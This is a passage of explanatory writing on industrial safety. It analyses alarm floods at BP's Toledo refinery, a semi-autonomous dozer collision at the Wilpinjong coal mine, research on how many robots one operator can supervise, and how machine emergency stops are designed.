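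The fuel gas drum's alarm sounded at 6:10, but the control room did not radio the outside operators until 6:16 or 6:17. In those seven minutes, 55 alarms came in. Although the drum's alarm was colour-coded as high priority, the Board concluded that the flood of alarms probably delayed the response. One board operator remembered feeling overwhelmed during the kind of takeover Bainbridge had warned about, with almost everything in manual and alarms "still just pouring in".

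The console's most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was also a clue to the source of the liquid. It warned of high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the alarm, which was easy to dismiss as a nuisance when it repeated that often.

Repetition was only part of the problem. The console received 765 alarms in those 75 minutes, and the six most frequent accounted for 47% of them. Removing those six would still have left about 54 alarms every 10 minutes, more than five times the usual threshold for an alarm flood.

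According to the Board, the night shift might have found the source of the naphtha and closed the valve if there had been fewer alarms. This is plausible but hard to prove. The absorber tower's alarms sounded 16 minutes before the tower overflowed, and a board operator could have closed the valve from the console. The operators knew naphtha was entering the tower, because they had sent it there. They expected to store it in the gas plant and in a half-empty drum beyond, but did not know the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the tower. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think, but they also needed to know about the closed outlet and the open gas line.

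A better display might have helped with that. In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The Board then recommended a display comparing the flow into a vessel with the flow out of it. The board operators at Toledo had no such display. It could have shown them that the absorber tower was filling with no outflow at the bottom.

### Why the refinery relied on its operators

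BP's internal guidance allowed a refinery to count an alarm as a layer of protection if the operator had enough time to respond. The Toledo refinery relied on alarms, relief valves and automatic furnace shutdown systems to guard against naphtha overflowing from the absorber tower. The relief valves protected the tower from excess pressure, but naphtha could escape through the gas line without opening them. The furnace systems could act only once liquid was in the fuel gas pipes, so only the operators could have prevented the overflow.

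An early design for the gas plant included an interlock that would have automatically closed the naphtha valve when the level in the absorber tower was high. A review team deleted it in 2016 because it judged the relief valve to be enough protection. The team had not considered that the tower might overflow into the fuel gas drum.

That happened in November 2019, after a boiler failure cut off the refinery's steam. Board operators opened the same valve to relieve the same overhead drum, and naphtha reached the fuel gas drum, but they closed the valve before any got to the furnaces. BP's investigators recommended measures against the blockage that cold weather had caused in the gas plant, but nothing to prevent another overflow. A 2020 hazard review of the gas plant left out the incident because a different unit's review covered the fuel gas drum.

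The Board criticized the refinery for assuming that operators would respond correctly without equipping them to do so. Draining vessels was routine, and the refinery's general procedure for it prohibited draining onto the ground. The refinery had no instructions for responding to a high level in the fuel gas drum, such as finding the source and stopping the flow before sending anyone to the drum. Its hazard study considered the drum filling with amine and water, but not with naphtha. The Board quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who finds it ironic that companies often blame operators for accidents after assuming in their hazard assessments that they would behave correctly.

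Training was also weak. The refinery had no simulator for the crude tower, and board operators often qualified with little or no experience of upsets, so they had to learn during real ones. After the fire, the US workplace safety regulator warned BP that rotating operators among several jobs could reduce their expertise in the unit they had first qualified for.

The drum's alarm also failed the time test. Naphtha reached a furnace 10 minutes after the alarm sounded, but Bridges's rule would have required more than 10 minutes for a response from the control room and more than 20 for work out in the plant. The refinery should not have counted the alarm as a dependable safeguard, even when few other alarms were sounding.

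### Why nobody stopped the plant in time

The refinery had given its workers stop-work authority, which was both the right and the responsibility to halt any job or process they believed to be unsafe. Some operating procedures also gave qualified operators full authority to shut down a unit. Several employees told the Board that they felt free to use this authority, and some had done so before.

Operators still asked for permission before acting that morning. As the hydrotreater's pipework shook, an outside operator radioed that it was going to tear something up and asked for approval to isolate the relief valve. At 7:48, outside operators asked to bypass the affected heat exchanger. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, first tried to lower the pressure by increasing cooling. He approved the bypass at 7:55, but the pipework had started leaking at 7:54, and the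 operators could no longer reach the valve safely. The Board concluded that a bypass in response to the initial leak might have avoided the pipe failure that led to the emergency shutdown.

That afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting down the crude tower or putting it into hot circulation, a safe state in which oil circulates through the tower at a lower furnace temperature and no fresh crude enters. Restarting from hot circulation would have been easier than restarting from a full shutdown. They decided against both options. One participant wrote an email summarizing the outcome but never sent it, and the Board found no evidence that the agreed actions reached the night shift. The night coordinator said he had never seen the refinery run in this condition and had no technical guidance for it.

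By evening, the board operators were trying to restore normal running. One told investigators that he had considered it a "normal upset" that they could bring under control. Stop-work authority is little use to someone who does not recognize the danger, and even someone who does may have to contradict colleagues who are working hard to recover the process. The Board therefore calls stop-work authority a last resort that cannot replace automatic protection. The coordinator used his authority at 6:27, after reports of smoke from the furnaces had made the decision easy, but by then it was too late.

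Pressure to keep producing may also have discouraged people from stopping. In 2007, an independent panel appointed after Texas City found that hourly workers at Toledo widely believed production mattered more than process safety. BP knew of no later assessment of the safety culture there. But the panel's evidence was 15 years old by the time of the fire and cannot explain particular decisions made that day.

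A numerical limit would have made the decision easier. The refinery's policy for abnormal situations was too narrow to cover the day's upsets. After the fire, the new owner wrote a procedure that specifies when operators must shut down the crude tower or put it into circulation. The Board concluded that under this procedure, operators would have done one or the other before noon, because the tower's pressure had passed the relief point twice by 11 a.m. The night shift would then have taken over a crude unit in a safe state.

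### What deserves an alarm

The main American standard on alarms is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers. It first requires engineers to confirm that each alarm is necessary, does not duplicate another and will not become a nuisance. If the operator would only pass the information on to someone else, another system can send it instead. For the tank in the first section, a level of 80% with the inlet jammed open needs an alarm, whereas a pump starting on schedule needs only a log entry. These checks matter because modern control software makes it easy to add alarms, and plants accumulate them.

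Alarm priorities, usually shown by colour or tone, help operators decide which alarm to deal with first. They work best when urgent alarms are rare. At Toledo, operators still took several minutes to respond to a high-priority alarm, and its colour could not show them where the liquid was coming from.

An alarm must also leave enough time for a response. The overhead drum had one alarm at 68% and another at 70%. Its level rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes, or more than 12 percentage points a minute, so the second alarm came within about 10 seconds of the first. At that rate, five minutes' warning before the drum was full would have required an alarm at 40% or lower, which would have sounded constantly because the drum normally ran at 47%. The drum needed an automatic response, or a limit on how fast operators could change the crude.

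Other techniques reduce repeated alarms. Suppose waves in the tank move the level between 79.5% and 80.5%. An alarm set at 80% will sound with every wave. With a deadband of 2 percentage points, it will not clear until the level falls below 78%, so it will sound only once. Engineers can also add an on-delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the level stays above 80% for, say, 15 seconds. That delay matters little for a tank that takes 10 minutes to overflow, but on the evening of the fire, the level in the overhead drum rose by 3 percentage points in 15 seconds. The Board found that fuller use of deadbands and delays would have made Toledo's alarm flood more manageable.

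Grouping combines related signals into one. If six sensors on a compressor react to the same failure, the operator can receive a single alarm for the compressor and open the details when needed. But a new and more serious fault may go unnoticed if it belongs to a group that is already in alarm.

### Suppressing alarms when the plant changes state

Many alarms are no longer useful once equipment stops. A low-flow alarm on a pump is useful while the pump should be running, but not after someone has deliberately switched the pump off. Control systems can automatically suppress such alarms or change their priority or set point. After a compressor trips, for example, the system might hide the dozens of low-pressure and low-flow alarms that follow and leave the trip alarm visible. This could reduce alarm floods more than deadbands can, because it removes many different alarms at once.

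Suppressing alarms safely also depends on the control system having correct information about the plant's state. At Toledo, staff considered the gas plant to be in bypass. A rule that suppressed alarms for a bypassed unit could have silenced the high-level alarms on the absorber tower just as it was filling with naphtha. A safer rule would check whether liquid could still enter the tower, for example from the position of the naphtha valve, instead of relying on the unit's bypass label. The refinery's later alarm policy allows suppression after a major event only if the alarms are irrelevant and hiding them cannot create a hazard.

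Operators can also shelve alarms, which means suppressing them by hand. A shelved alarm disappears from the active list and returns after a set time, up to 12 hours at Toledo. Shelving helps when an operator is already dealing with the problem. The board operator who shelved the absorber tower's two alarms at 6:06 presumably thought this was the case, but the tower began overflowing three minutes later. Under ISA-18.2, engineers can make certain safety alarms impossible to shelve.

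A configuration error had disabled the control-room alarm for the gas detector nearest the fuel gas drum. The detector's horn sounded outside and its reading was available on the console, but nothing alerted the board operators to it. The 2003 North American blackout involved a larger failure of this kind, when a utility's alarm software stopped working without its operators realizing. Before suppressing more alarms, engineers therefore need a way to check that the remaining ones still work.

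Vendors have also begun trials of software that predicts alarms. During an alarm flood, each prediction would give the operator another message to read, so it would help only if it replaced other messages or identified their common cause.

### Ten alarms in ten minutes

The threshold of 10 alarms in 10 minutes appears in guidance from the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group that BP, Honeywell, Shell and other companies founded in 1994, according to ISA. The consortium presents it as the most that people can analyse and react to in that time. The Board found the same figure in ISA-18.2, BP's guidance and other industry documents. It calls the figure a commonly accepted performance target but notes that the true limit varies with the process, the site and the person.

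Ten alarms in 10 minutes is already demanding. The tank operator in the first section needed four minutes to diagnose a single fault, so four such alarms would take 16 minutes. The threshold therefore makes sense only if most alarms need very little thought. It is better treated as a sign that the alarm system is in trouble than as a workload operators can safely handle.

The other widely used guide, EEMUA 191, comes from a British-based association of companies that own and operate industrial plants. It sets limits for the period after a major upset, when even a good system will produce many alarms. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as hard to cope with. It describes more than 100 as excessive and says operators will very likely stop using the alarm system at that rate. Toledo averaged 102 alarms per 10 minutes in the 75 minutes before the fire. The consortium recommends an assessment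 whenever the peak exceeds 50, and Toledo's rate was above that for a total of four hours that day.

ISA first published ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The 2016 edition recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One percent of 30 days is 7.2 hours. The Board pointed out that a plant could have a seven-hour flood every month and still meet the target. If the whole flood fell on one 12-hour shift, the operator would be overloaded for more than half the shift.

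A monthly average can hide a severe alarm flood. On 20 September, the day of the fire, Toledo's console was in flood for 16.5 hours, which is 68.75% of the day but only 2.3% of a 30-day month. In August, when the crude unit restarted after a partial shutdown, the console was in flood for 3.94% of the month, and BP's scale rated that month "improving". By this measure, September could look better than August.

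The measure also counts a period with 11 alarms the same as one with 281, so it does not reflect how severe a flood is. ISA-18.2 advises companies to analyse the number of floods, how long each lasts, how many alarms it contains and its peak rate, but sets no targets for them, and the Board asked ISA to add some. Targets for individual floods would identify days like 20 September, though a plant under pressure to meet them might suppress alarms that its operators need.

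### What has changed since the fire

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) issued seven recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. Four went to Ohio Refining Company, which now owns and runs the refinery. None went to BP, because it no longer operated there.

The most useful changes reduce the need for anyone to intervene. The new owner has limited how far the valve to the gas plant can open, which restricts the flow to about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the old line from the fuel gas drum to the flare could carry. The drum now drains to the flare automatically when the level reaches 5%. Staff have blocked the drain to the sewer. An alarm now warns them if the two level instruments differ by more than 10%, which is a strong sign that the liquid is naphtha or something similar.

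These measures cover only the units involved in the fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024) on overflow protection praises the work but says the recommendation remains open because it applies to every vessel in the refinery.

The new owner's first revised alarm policy, in June 2023, still measured alarm floods only by the month. The owner has since added daily measurements and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. It also reviewed which alarms were necessary, and reported that this had significantly improved the crude unit's console. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted these actions in December 2024, but its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on alarms gives no alarm counts from before or after the changes. The alarm rate during another serious upset would best show whether the changes worked.

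The company also wrote a stop-work procedure with help from the union. The procedure includes examples of abnormal situations in which workers should consider stopping work, according to *Board Action Report*, a memo from the Board's acting general counsel (Messer, 2025). Employees and contractors have been trained on it and will have refresher training every two years. The Board accepted a set of new and revised policies in place of the broader abnormal-situation policy it had requested, according to a second memo (Messer, 2025).

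Changes to industry guidance are taking longer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) on ISA-18.2 reports that ISA intends to add targets for individual alarm floods and has provided a timetable. The Board also asked the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, for guidance on preventing pressure vessels from overflowing. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report* (2026), that recommendation was still open in July 2026, nearly four years after the fire.

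## The Wilpinjong dozer collision of 2019: one operator watching three machines

On 27 May 2019, a self-driving bulldozer hit an occupied excavator at Wilpinjong, an open-cut coal mine in New South Wales. The collision damaged the excavator and trapped its driver in the cab, but he was not injured. The person supervising the mine's three self-driving bulldozers had no warning of the collision, whereas the board operators at Toledo had received far more signals than they could use. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reconstructs the accident.

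### How the dozers worked

The mine uses dozers to push aside the rock and soil that cover the coal. Each dozer works in a strip called a slot, pushing material forward and then reversing to the back, near the foot of a steep rock face called the highwall. In May 2019, the work area was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, with 30 slots. An excavator cleared loose material from behind the slots and heaped it into a windrow, a bank that separated the excavator from the dozers. The excavator and the dozers normally worked in opposite halves of the area and then swapped. A site rule barred manned machines from any slot that a dozer was using.

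The remote operator sat in a trailer fitted with screens and a copy of the dozer's controls. To start a job, the operator assigned a dozer to a slot, planned the work and made the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeated the push by itself until it finished the job or had made 12 passes without human input. After 12 passes, the operator had to reconnect before the dozer could continue. This limit ensured occasional contact with each dozer, but nobody had to check behind a dozer before it reversed.

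Each dozer carried four cameras, one facing backwards. The main screen showed all four views from whichever dozer the operator had selected, and a small side panel showed two views from each of the others. Another screen could show the whole area from above, but the aerial cameras shared that screen with a mapping system, and nobody had reset them that day.

The mine also had two geofences, virtual boundaries that rely on satellite positioning. The outer one sounded an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, but could not stop the vehicle. The inner one stopped any semi-autonomous dozer that tried to leave. Neither could have prevented this collision, because the excavator's work kept it inside both fences throughout the shift. The excavator did not carry the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its connection to the other positioning system, so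 neither the dozers' control system nor the remote operator's map showed its position. The driver relied on the radio and on what he could see.

### From the lunch break to the collision

A trainee was controlling the three dozers under the supervision of an experienced operator. After lunch, they discussed the afternoon's work with the excavator driver but did not cover each dozer's location. The driver thought that all three had moved to the southern end of the area, but one was still in slot 16, about 50 metres north of the others.

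At 1:30 p.m., the excavator began working southwards along the highwall, knocking down loose rock. The windrow between the excavator and the slots blocked its driver's view of the dozer. The windrow ended at slot 16, and the excavator moved into the slot, facing the highwall, as the dozer was reversing towards it. The remote operator had been watching a second dozer, then had switched to the third when it stopped pushing, to find the fault.

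At about 1:40, the dozer hit the back of the excavator and pushed the 120-tonne machine about 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the highwall. The dozer hit the excavator several more times as it kept driving toward its programmed position. Eventually its tracks lost their grip, and after five seconds the control system registered a fault and stopped it, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The driver's first radio call did not get through because other people were talking. By the time he had changed channels and reached the remote operator, the dozer had stopped.

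The dozer stopped because it could not move as expected, and it had no way to detect that it had hit something. A small vehicle might not have resisted enough to make the tracks slip.

### Who lacked what

The remote operator and the excavator driver lacked different things:

| Requirement | Remote operator | Excavator driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No alarm, only small pictures on a side panel | None before the impact |
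| Understanding | Did not know the excavator was entering slot 16 | Thought the dozers were all further south |
| Time | Probably seconds | None before the impact, then about 14 seconds |
| Authority | Could override any dozer | Could ask for a stop |
| Means | Remote controls for every dozer | A radio on a busy channel |

After the impact, the driver knew what was happening but could not stop the dozer, and the operator who could have stopped it did not know. A stop button in the excavator would have let the driver stop the dozer, even if the operator had been no more attentive.

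Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, point out that the camera pictures contained the necessary information. They find it entirely understandable that an operator looking for a fault on one dozer missed a small picture from another, since people are poor at this kind of watching. The regulator stresses the missing position data. Both were missed opportunities, but an alarm based on position data could have drawn the operator's attention, which a silent picture could not.

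The mine's risk assessment identified a better safeguard, collision avoidance equipment for manned machines, but the mine decided that this was not reasonably practicable. The mine started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, had three by 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. The assessment did not consider whether more dozers, moving more often, needed additional protection. On the day of the collision, staff had moved dozers by remote control at least five times before 1:30 p.m., an unusually high number. The investigators found that such frequent movements made the windrow an unreliable barrier. A supervisor and a mine examiner inspected the area at about 10:30 a.m., but the mine's inspections did not identify the gap.

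### How many machines one person can supervise

Caterpillar's *Cat Command for Dozing in Mining*, a current product page, advertises that a single operator can manage up to four semi-autonomous dozers. Whether that is realistic depends mainly on how long a dozer can run without attention and how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave the name "fan-out" to the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the related idea of neglect tolerance to work out how much free time a robot leaves its operator for managing others. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

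number of machines = (time left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Suppose each pass takes two minutes, so a dozer can run by itself for 24 minutes before it reaches its limit of 12 passes. Suppose also that the operator needs 8 minutes to set up each job, including the first push. While one dozer runs, the operator can set up three others (24 ÷ 8 = 3), for a total of four.

Four dozers is a theoretical maximum, because each needs 8 minutes of the operator's work in every 32, which leaves no time for a radio call or a break. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three dozers would take up 75% of the operator's time, and two would take up 50%. On these figures, a cautious mine would give each operator two dozers.

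The "time left alone" also assumes ordinary conditions. A dozer in an empty slot might safely run unattended for 24 minutes, but not at all once an excavator enters the slot. At Wilpinjong, the operator had no way of knowing that conditions had changed.

### When two machines need help at once

More than one dozer can need help at the same time. With three dozers, each of the other two occupies the operator for a quarter of the time. If they need help at random moments, there is about a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) that both are running by themselves when the third needs help. The operator will therefore be busy at least 44% of the times the third dozer needs help. It may have to wait up to 8 minutes for the operator to finish one job, or up to 16 if the operator has to help both of the others first.

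The same problem appears at much lower workloads. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn tasks with occasional human help, estimated the workload of one person responsible for ten robots. In its most demanding task, handling test tubes, each robot needed 42 seconds of help in a 1,365-second run, so ten robots would occupy the person for 30.8% of the time. The paper warns that this average does not limit how many robots can need help at once or how long they might wait. If the robots need help at random times, about a quarter of requests would arrive while the person was helping another robot. The paper suggests pausing only the robot that needs help, but has not tested this.

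Interventions also vary in length, which an average doesn't show. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used pilot tests to estimate how many drones one person could manage. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Around half of the interventions were launches after charging, which took 5 seconds. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, and replanning a route about 51. These figures imply a limit of roughly 9 to 12 drones. But if a collision warning arrives just after the pilot has started replanning another drone's route, the pilot must abandon that task or leave the warning unanswered for most of a minute.

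A long wait for the operator is acceptable if the machine is in a safe state. A dozer that has stopped after completing its 12 passes loses only production while it waits. The dozer in slot 16 was still moving and had not sent a request for help, so it was never in the operator's queue.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation to test how often this happens. Twelve people, mostly students and military personnel, each supervised four military drones for two half-hour sessions. When several drones needed attention at once, the average wait in the queue was 35 seconds. When a drone had a problem that the person had not noticed, the average delay was 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

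They added these delays to the time per intervention in the formula. In the dozer example, an average delay of 4 minutes would reduce the limit to 24 ÷ (8 + 4) + 1, or three dozers. In the harder session of the experiment, including the delays reduced the estimated number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on how the computer helped. The smallest reduction was for people whose computer armed and fired weapons unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds. The largest was for people whose computer predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. These people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

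These percentages are rough because the experiment had only three people for each type of computer help. A problem counted as unnoticed only while the person was doing nothing else, so the experiment did not measure the situation at Wilpinjong, where work on one machine kept the operator from noticing another.

More recently, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots a person could manage. They distinguish how long a robot can run by itself from how long the person thinks it can. The further apart these two times are, the fewer robots the person can handle. By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found through mathematics and simulation that the largest workable team was never smaller than the usual estimate. However, its simulated robots were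 surveying an area, where a delay wasted time but endangered no one. For machines that can injure people, the usual estimate is better treated as an upper limit.

### What mines have found in practice

At Northparkes, an underground copper and gold mine in New South Wales, operators fill each loader's bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives itself to the dumping point and back. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) draws on a visit to the mine and interviews with operators, safety staff and the project manager. The crews found that one person could control four loaders but that this was too tiring, so they settled on three. Some crews assigned three loaders to each operator, while others let any of their three operators control any loader. Sharing should shorten the time a loader waits for help, because any free operator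 can respond.

The mine also reduced the number of fault alarms. Operators had to acknowledge every message, including many that mattered only to engineers. At least once, an operator who had become used to these messages failed to react to a critical one.

In *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas studied automated loaders at another underground mine. They interviewed ten people, five of them control room operators, and observed the work for three days. Some operators ran one loader and others up to three. All the system's alarms were visual, so an operator looking at the wrong screen could miss one. The Wi-Fi often failed, and handovers between shifts were short and inconsistent. One operator found the control room about as demanding as driving, while another found it harder, especially concentrating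 after a long period of monitoring. Ten interviews at one mine cannot show how common these problems are, but the poor handovers resemble the incomplete discussion after lunch at Wilpinjong.

Workloads can be heavier in control rooms for driverless trucks. The 2024 review by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quotes a controller from a doctoral study of one mine, who said that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average and called the work "relentless". It also quotes Chirgwin, who studied several control rooms and saw controllers go up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break. Often nobody was available to replace them. When someone took a break, a colleague or supervisor might cover that person's machines as well as their own, so a mine may exceed its planned number of machines per person several times a day.

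*The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024) reports on five workshops with developers of autonomous mining systems, one with two participants and the others averaging six. The developers expected people to keep control of many critical functions and to have the final say, but also expected them increasingly to support the automatic system instead of being supported by it. These predictions leave open how many machines each person would have to support.

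### The automatic stop and the portable stop

After the collision, Wilpinjong relied less on the remote operator to notice danger. It fitted the excavator with a system that shares its position with the dozers. The system gives an alert if a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre of rotation, and stops the dozer at 20 metres. This protective stop, which a safety device triggers automatically, works whether the dozer is driving itself or under remote control. The system also stops a dozer if the excavator enters that dozer's active slot, as happened on the day of the collision.

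A dozer reversing at 10 km/h would cover the 5 metres between the alert boundary and the stop boundary in 1.8 seconds, so the remote operator could hardly notice the alert, work out which dozer had caused it and respond before the automatic stop. The alert may still help the excavator driver avoid a needless stop, but the automatic stop at 20 metres provides the protection. The excavator takes up some of that distance, and the dozer needs the rest to stop.

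The second addition is an emergency stop that any worker can use for any reason. Everyone who enters the dozers' work area must carry a portable device that stops every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres. The opposite corners of the 2019 work area were about 330 metres apart, so a device anywhere inside could reach all the dozers. According to International Coal News' *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*, excavator drivers can also stop all the dozers from the cab.

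Because the device stops every dozer at once, a worker in danger does not have to identify the right one. It also gives the person most likely to notice the problem the authority and means to act without a clear radio channel. But that person still has to notice the danger. The excavator driver was facing the highwall and could have used the device only after the first impact. It might have shortened the 14 seconds, whereas the automatic stop could have prevented the collision.

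The mine also now requires manned machines to stay at least two slots away from an active dozer. If the 30 slots were equally wide, this is about 20 metres, roughly the same as the stop boundary. Anyone entering or leaving the area must talk to the remote operator, which should prevent misunderstandings about where the dozers are. The aerial cameras now have their own screen, and staff must use a checklist to confirm before work starts that the cameras, geofences and stop systems are working.

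With these measures in place, the mine no longer needs windrows inside the dozers' area. This trade is questionable. The windrow was a poor barrier because it had a gap that nobody noticed and dozer movements kept damaging it, but it did not depend on electronics and a driver could see it. The new system protects the excavator only if both machines report their positions correctly. On the day of the collision, the excavator kept working even though its existing positioning equipment was out of order. The checklist should now reveal such a fault at the start of a shift, but a unit could still fail later in the day. Keeping the windrow where practical would have provided a second, independent layer of protection.

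### The 30-second override

Once the automatic stop has halted a dozer 19 metres from the excavator, it also prevents the dozer from moving away. The mine's system therefore has an override that suspends the stop for 30 seconds so that the operator can recover the dozer by remote control. Without the override, someone might have to walk up to the dozer and drive it away by hand, which has its own dangers.

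The override temporarily brings back the original hazard while an occupied excavator is likely to be nearby. At a walking pace of 4 km/h, a dozer could travel 33 metres during the 30-second override, more than enough to reach the excavator. The override lasts more than twice as long as the collision did. If the operator selects the wrong direction or misreads the camera picture, the excavator driver's stop control is the main remaining protection.

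Like the timed pause that Herrmann proposed for automatic braking in trucks, the override ends automatically after a set time, which prevents the common mistake of forgetting to restore the protection. But the danger depends on where the dozer goes, which the time limit does not restrict. A safer override would allow only slow movement away from the excavator and require the driver to confirm by radio that he was ready.

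Caterpillar's system responds more strictly when a dozer breaches an avoidance zone. It stops the machine, applies the parking brake and locks it out. Recovery is slower, but the machine cannot start moving again by accident. Mines have reason to be cautious about overrides. After two driverless trucks in Western Australia moved as workers were boarding them, the state regulator listed staff's ability to override critical safety controls among the causes, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues.

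## The emergency stop: how it works, and robots that cannot simply be switched off

The portable stop that workers at Wilpinjong now carry works because a stopped dozer harms nobody. Most factory machines are also harmless once stopped, so their emergency stops mainly have to cut power to the motor quickly and reliably. A robot that balances on two legs, however, falls over when it loses power, and engineers are still writing the rules for stopping it.

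### From the button to the motor

A well-designed emergency stop breaks an electrical circuit that must stay closed for the motor to run, rather than sending a request to the controller. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, describes a typical circuit for a machine with three buttons.

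Each button has two contacts on separate circuits, and a press forces both open. A small, dedicated safety module detects the break and switches off two relays. Either relay can cut off the motor by itself. A broken wire has the same effect as a press, so many faults stop the machine instead of disabling the button.

The dangerous faults are those that leave the motor running. If the contacts of one relay weld together, the other relay still cuts the power at the next press, so nobody notices the weld. The safety module detects it by checking an extra contact in each relay, mechanically linked to the main ones, and blocks the next start until someone has repaired the relay. The module also compares the button's two circuits to detect a contact that failed to open or a short circuit between the wires.

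These checks find faults only when the parts move. In the handbook's example, the relays switch about twice a month, when someone starts the machine, and the company has someone press every button at least once a year. Hauke and colleagues calculate a dangerous failure rate of 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 1,300 years of continuous running. If a fault could stay hidden for a whole year, the stop would fail in roughly four presses out of 10,000. An operator's response to an alarm fails about one time in ten, so in an emergency stop the person is probably much more likely to fail than the wiring.

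Connecting several devices to one module saves cable but makes faults harder to find. If one contact in the first button sticks, pressing that button opens only one circuit, and the module detects a mismatch. If someone then presses the second button, both circuits open normally, and some modules will treat the mismatch as resolved. The contact in the first button is still stuck, and a second fault there could disable that button.

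The controller is not part of this chain, because a frozen controller could fail to act on the button press. In another of the handbook's circuits, however, an ordinary controller monitors the switches on two guards and can cut the motor's power if it detects a fault. It cannot keep the power on once the safety module has cut it.

### What a press must do

The main rules for the button come from *Safety of machinery* (2015), an International Organization for Standardization standard better known as ISO 13850. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must work at all times and in every operating mode. The stop takes priority over everything else the machine is doing but must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

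The stop also latches, so it stays in force and blocks any start command until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, because the person who releases it may not see a colleague still reaching into the machinery, so someone has to give a separate start command.

A mechanic repairing the machine needs to isolate it with a switch that locks in the off position, because anyone can twist a latched emergency stop button back and press start. ISO 13850 states that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up.

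The most demanding rule is that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the emergency stop. The designer has to consider them in advance and make sure the stop creates no new hazard. This removes one reason to hesitate, but not another that Herrmann gave, the cost of lost production. The standard exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk.

### Three ways to stop a motor

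IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, by the factory robot arm maker Universal Robots, summarizes them, and *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, also identifies which ones engineers may use in an emergency.

| Category | What the machine does | Power to the motors | Allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
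| 0 | Stops without control | Cut at once | Yes |
| 1 | Brakes under control | Cut after the machine has stopped | Yes |
| 2 | Brakes under control | Stays on | No |

Cutting the power at once is the simplest method, but a motor without power cannot brake. A heavy saw blade might take 40 seconds to coast to a halt, but only 4 seconds if the motor slows it down. A category 1 stop, which brakes the motor before cutting the power, would remove the danger 36 seconds sooner. However, it relies on the motor's electronics during braking, and these may be faulty. A timer that cuts the power after, say, 5 seconds limits the damage if the braking fails.

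Category 2 suits a planned pause in which the machine must hold its position. It is unsuitable for an emergency because the motor still has power, and a fault or stray command could restart it. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* advises choosing the category from a risk assessment of the machine.

### Why the button is only a backup

ISO 13850 calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it in place of guards or other safety functions. An earlier edition, ISO (1996), called it a backup. An emergency stop button works only if someone notices the danger, understands it and reaches the button in time, whereas a fence or a light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, protects even people who haven't noticed the danger.

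Two early deaths show what happens when one of these is missing. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death of Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford factory in Michigan, on 25 January 1979. When the automated inventory system served by the factory's parts-picking robots had a problem, Williams climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts himself, and a robot's arm struck him from behind and killed him. He probably never saw the arm coming, so even a stop button in his hand would have been useless.

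In 1981, the maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over the fence around a robot at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, instead of opening the gate, which would have cut the robot's power. Press reports at the time said that he then accidentally switched the robot on and that its arm pinned him against another machine. His colleagues could not stop the robot because they did not know how it worked.

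The rule that a single action must stop the machine addresses the problem Urada's colleagues faced. It would have done less for Urada himself, because halting the arm would have left him pinned. A barrier he could not climb could have kept him away from the robot, or a sensor inside the fence could have stopped it before it touched him.

### How far away a safeguard has to be

A light curtain must be far enough from the danger that the machine stops before a person can reach it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third and current edition of ISO 13855, sets out how to calculate this separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula:

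S = (K × T) + D + Z

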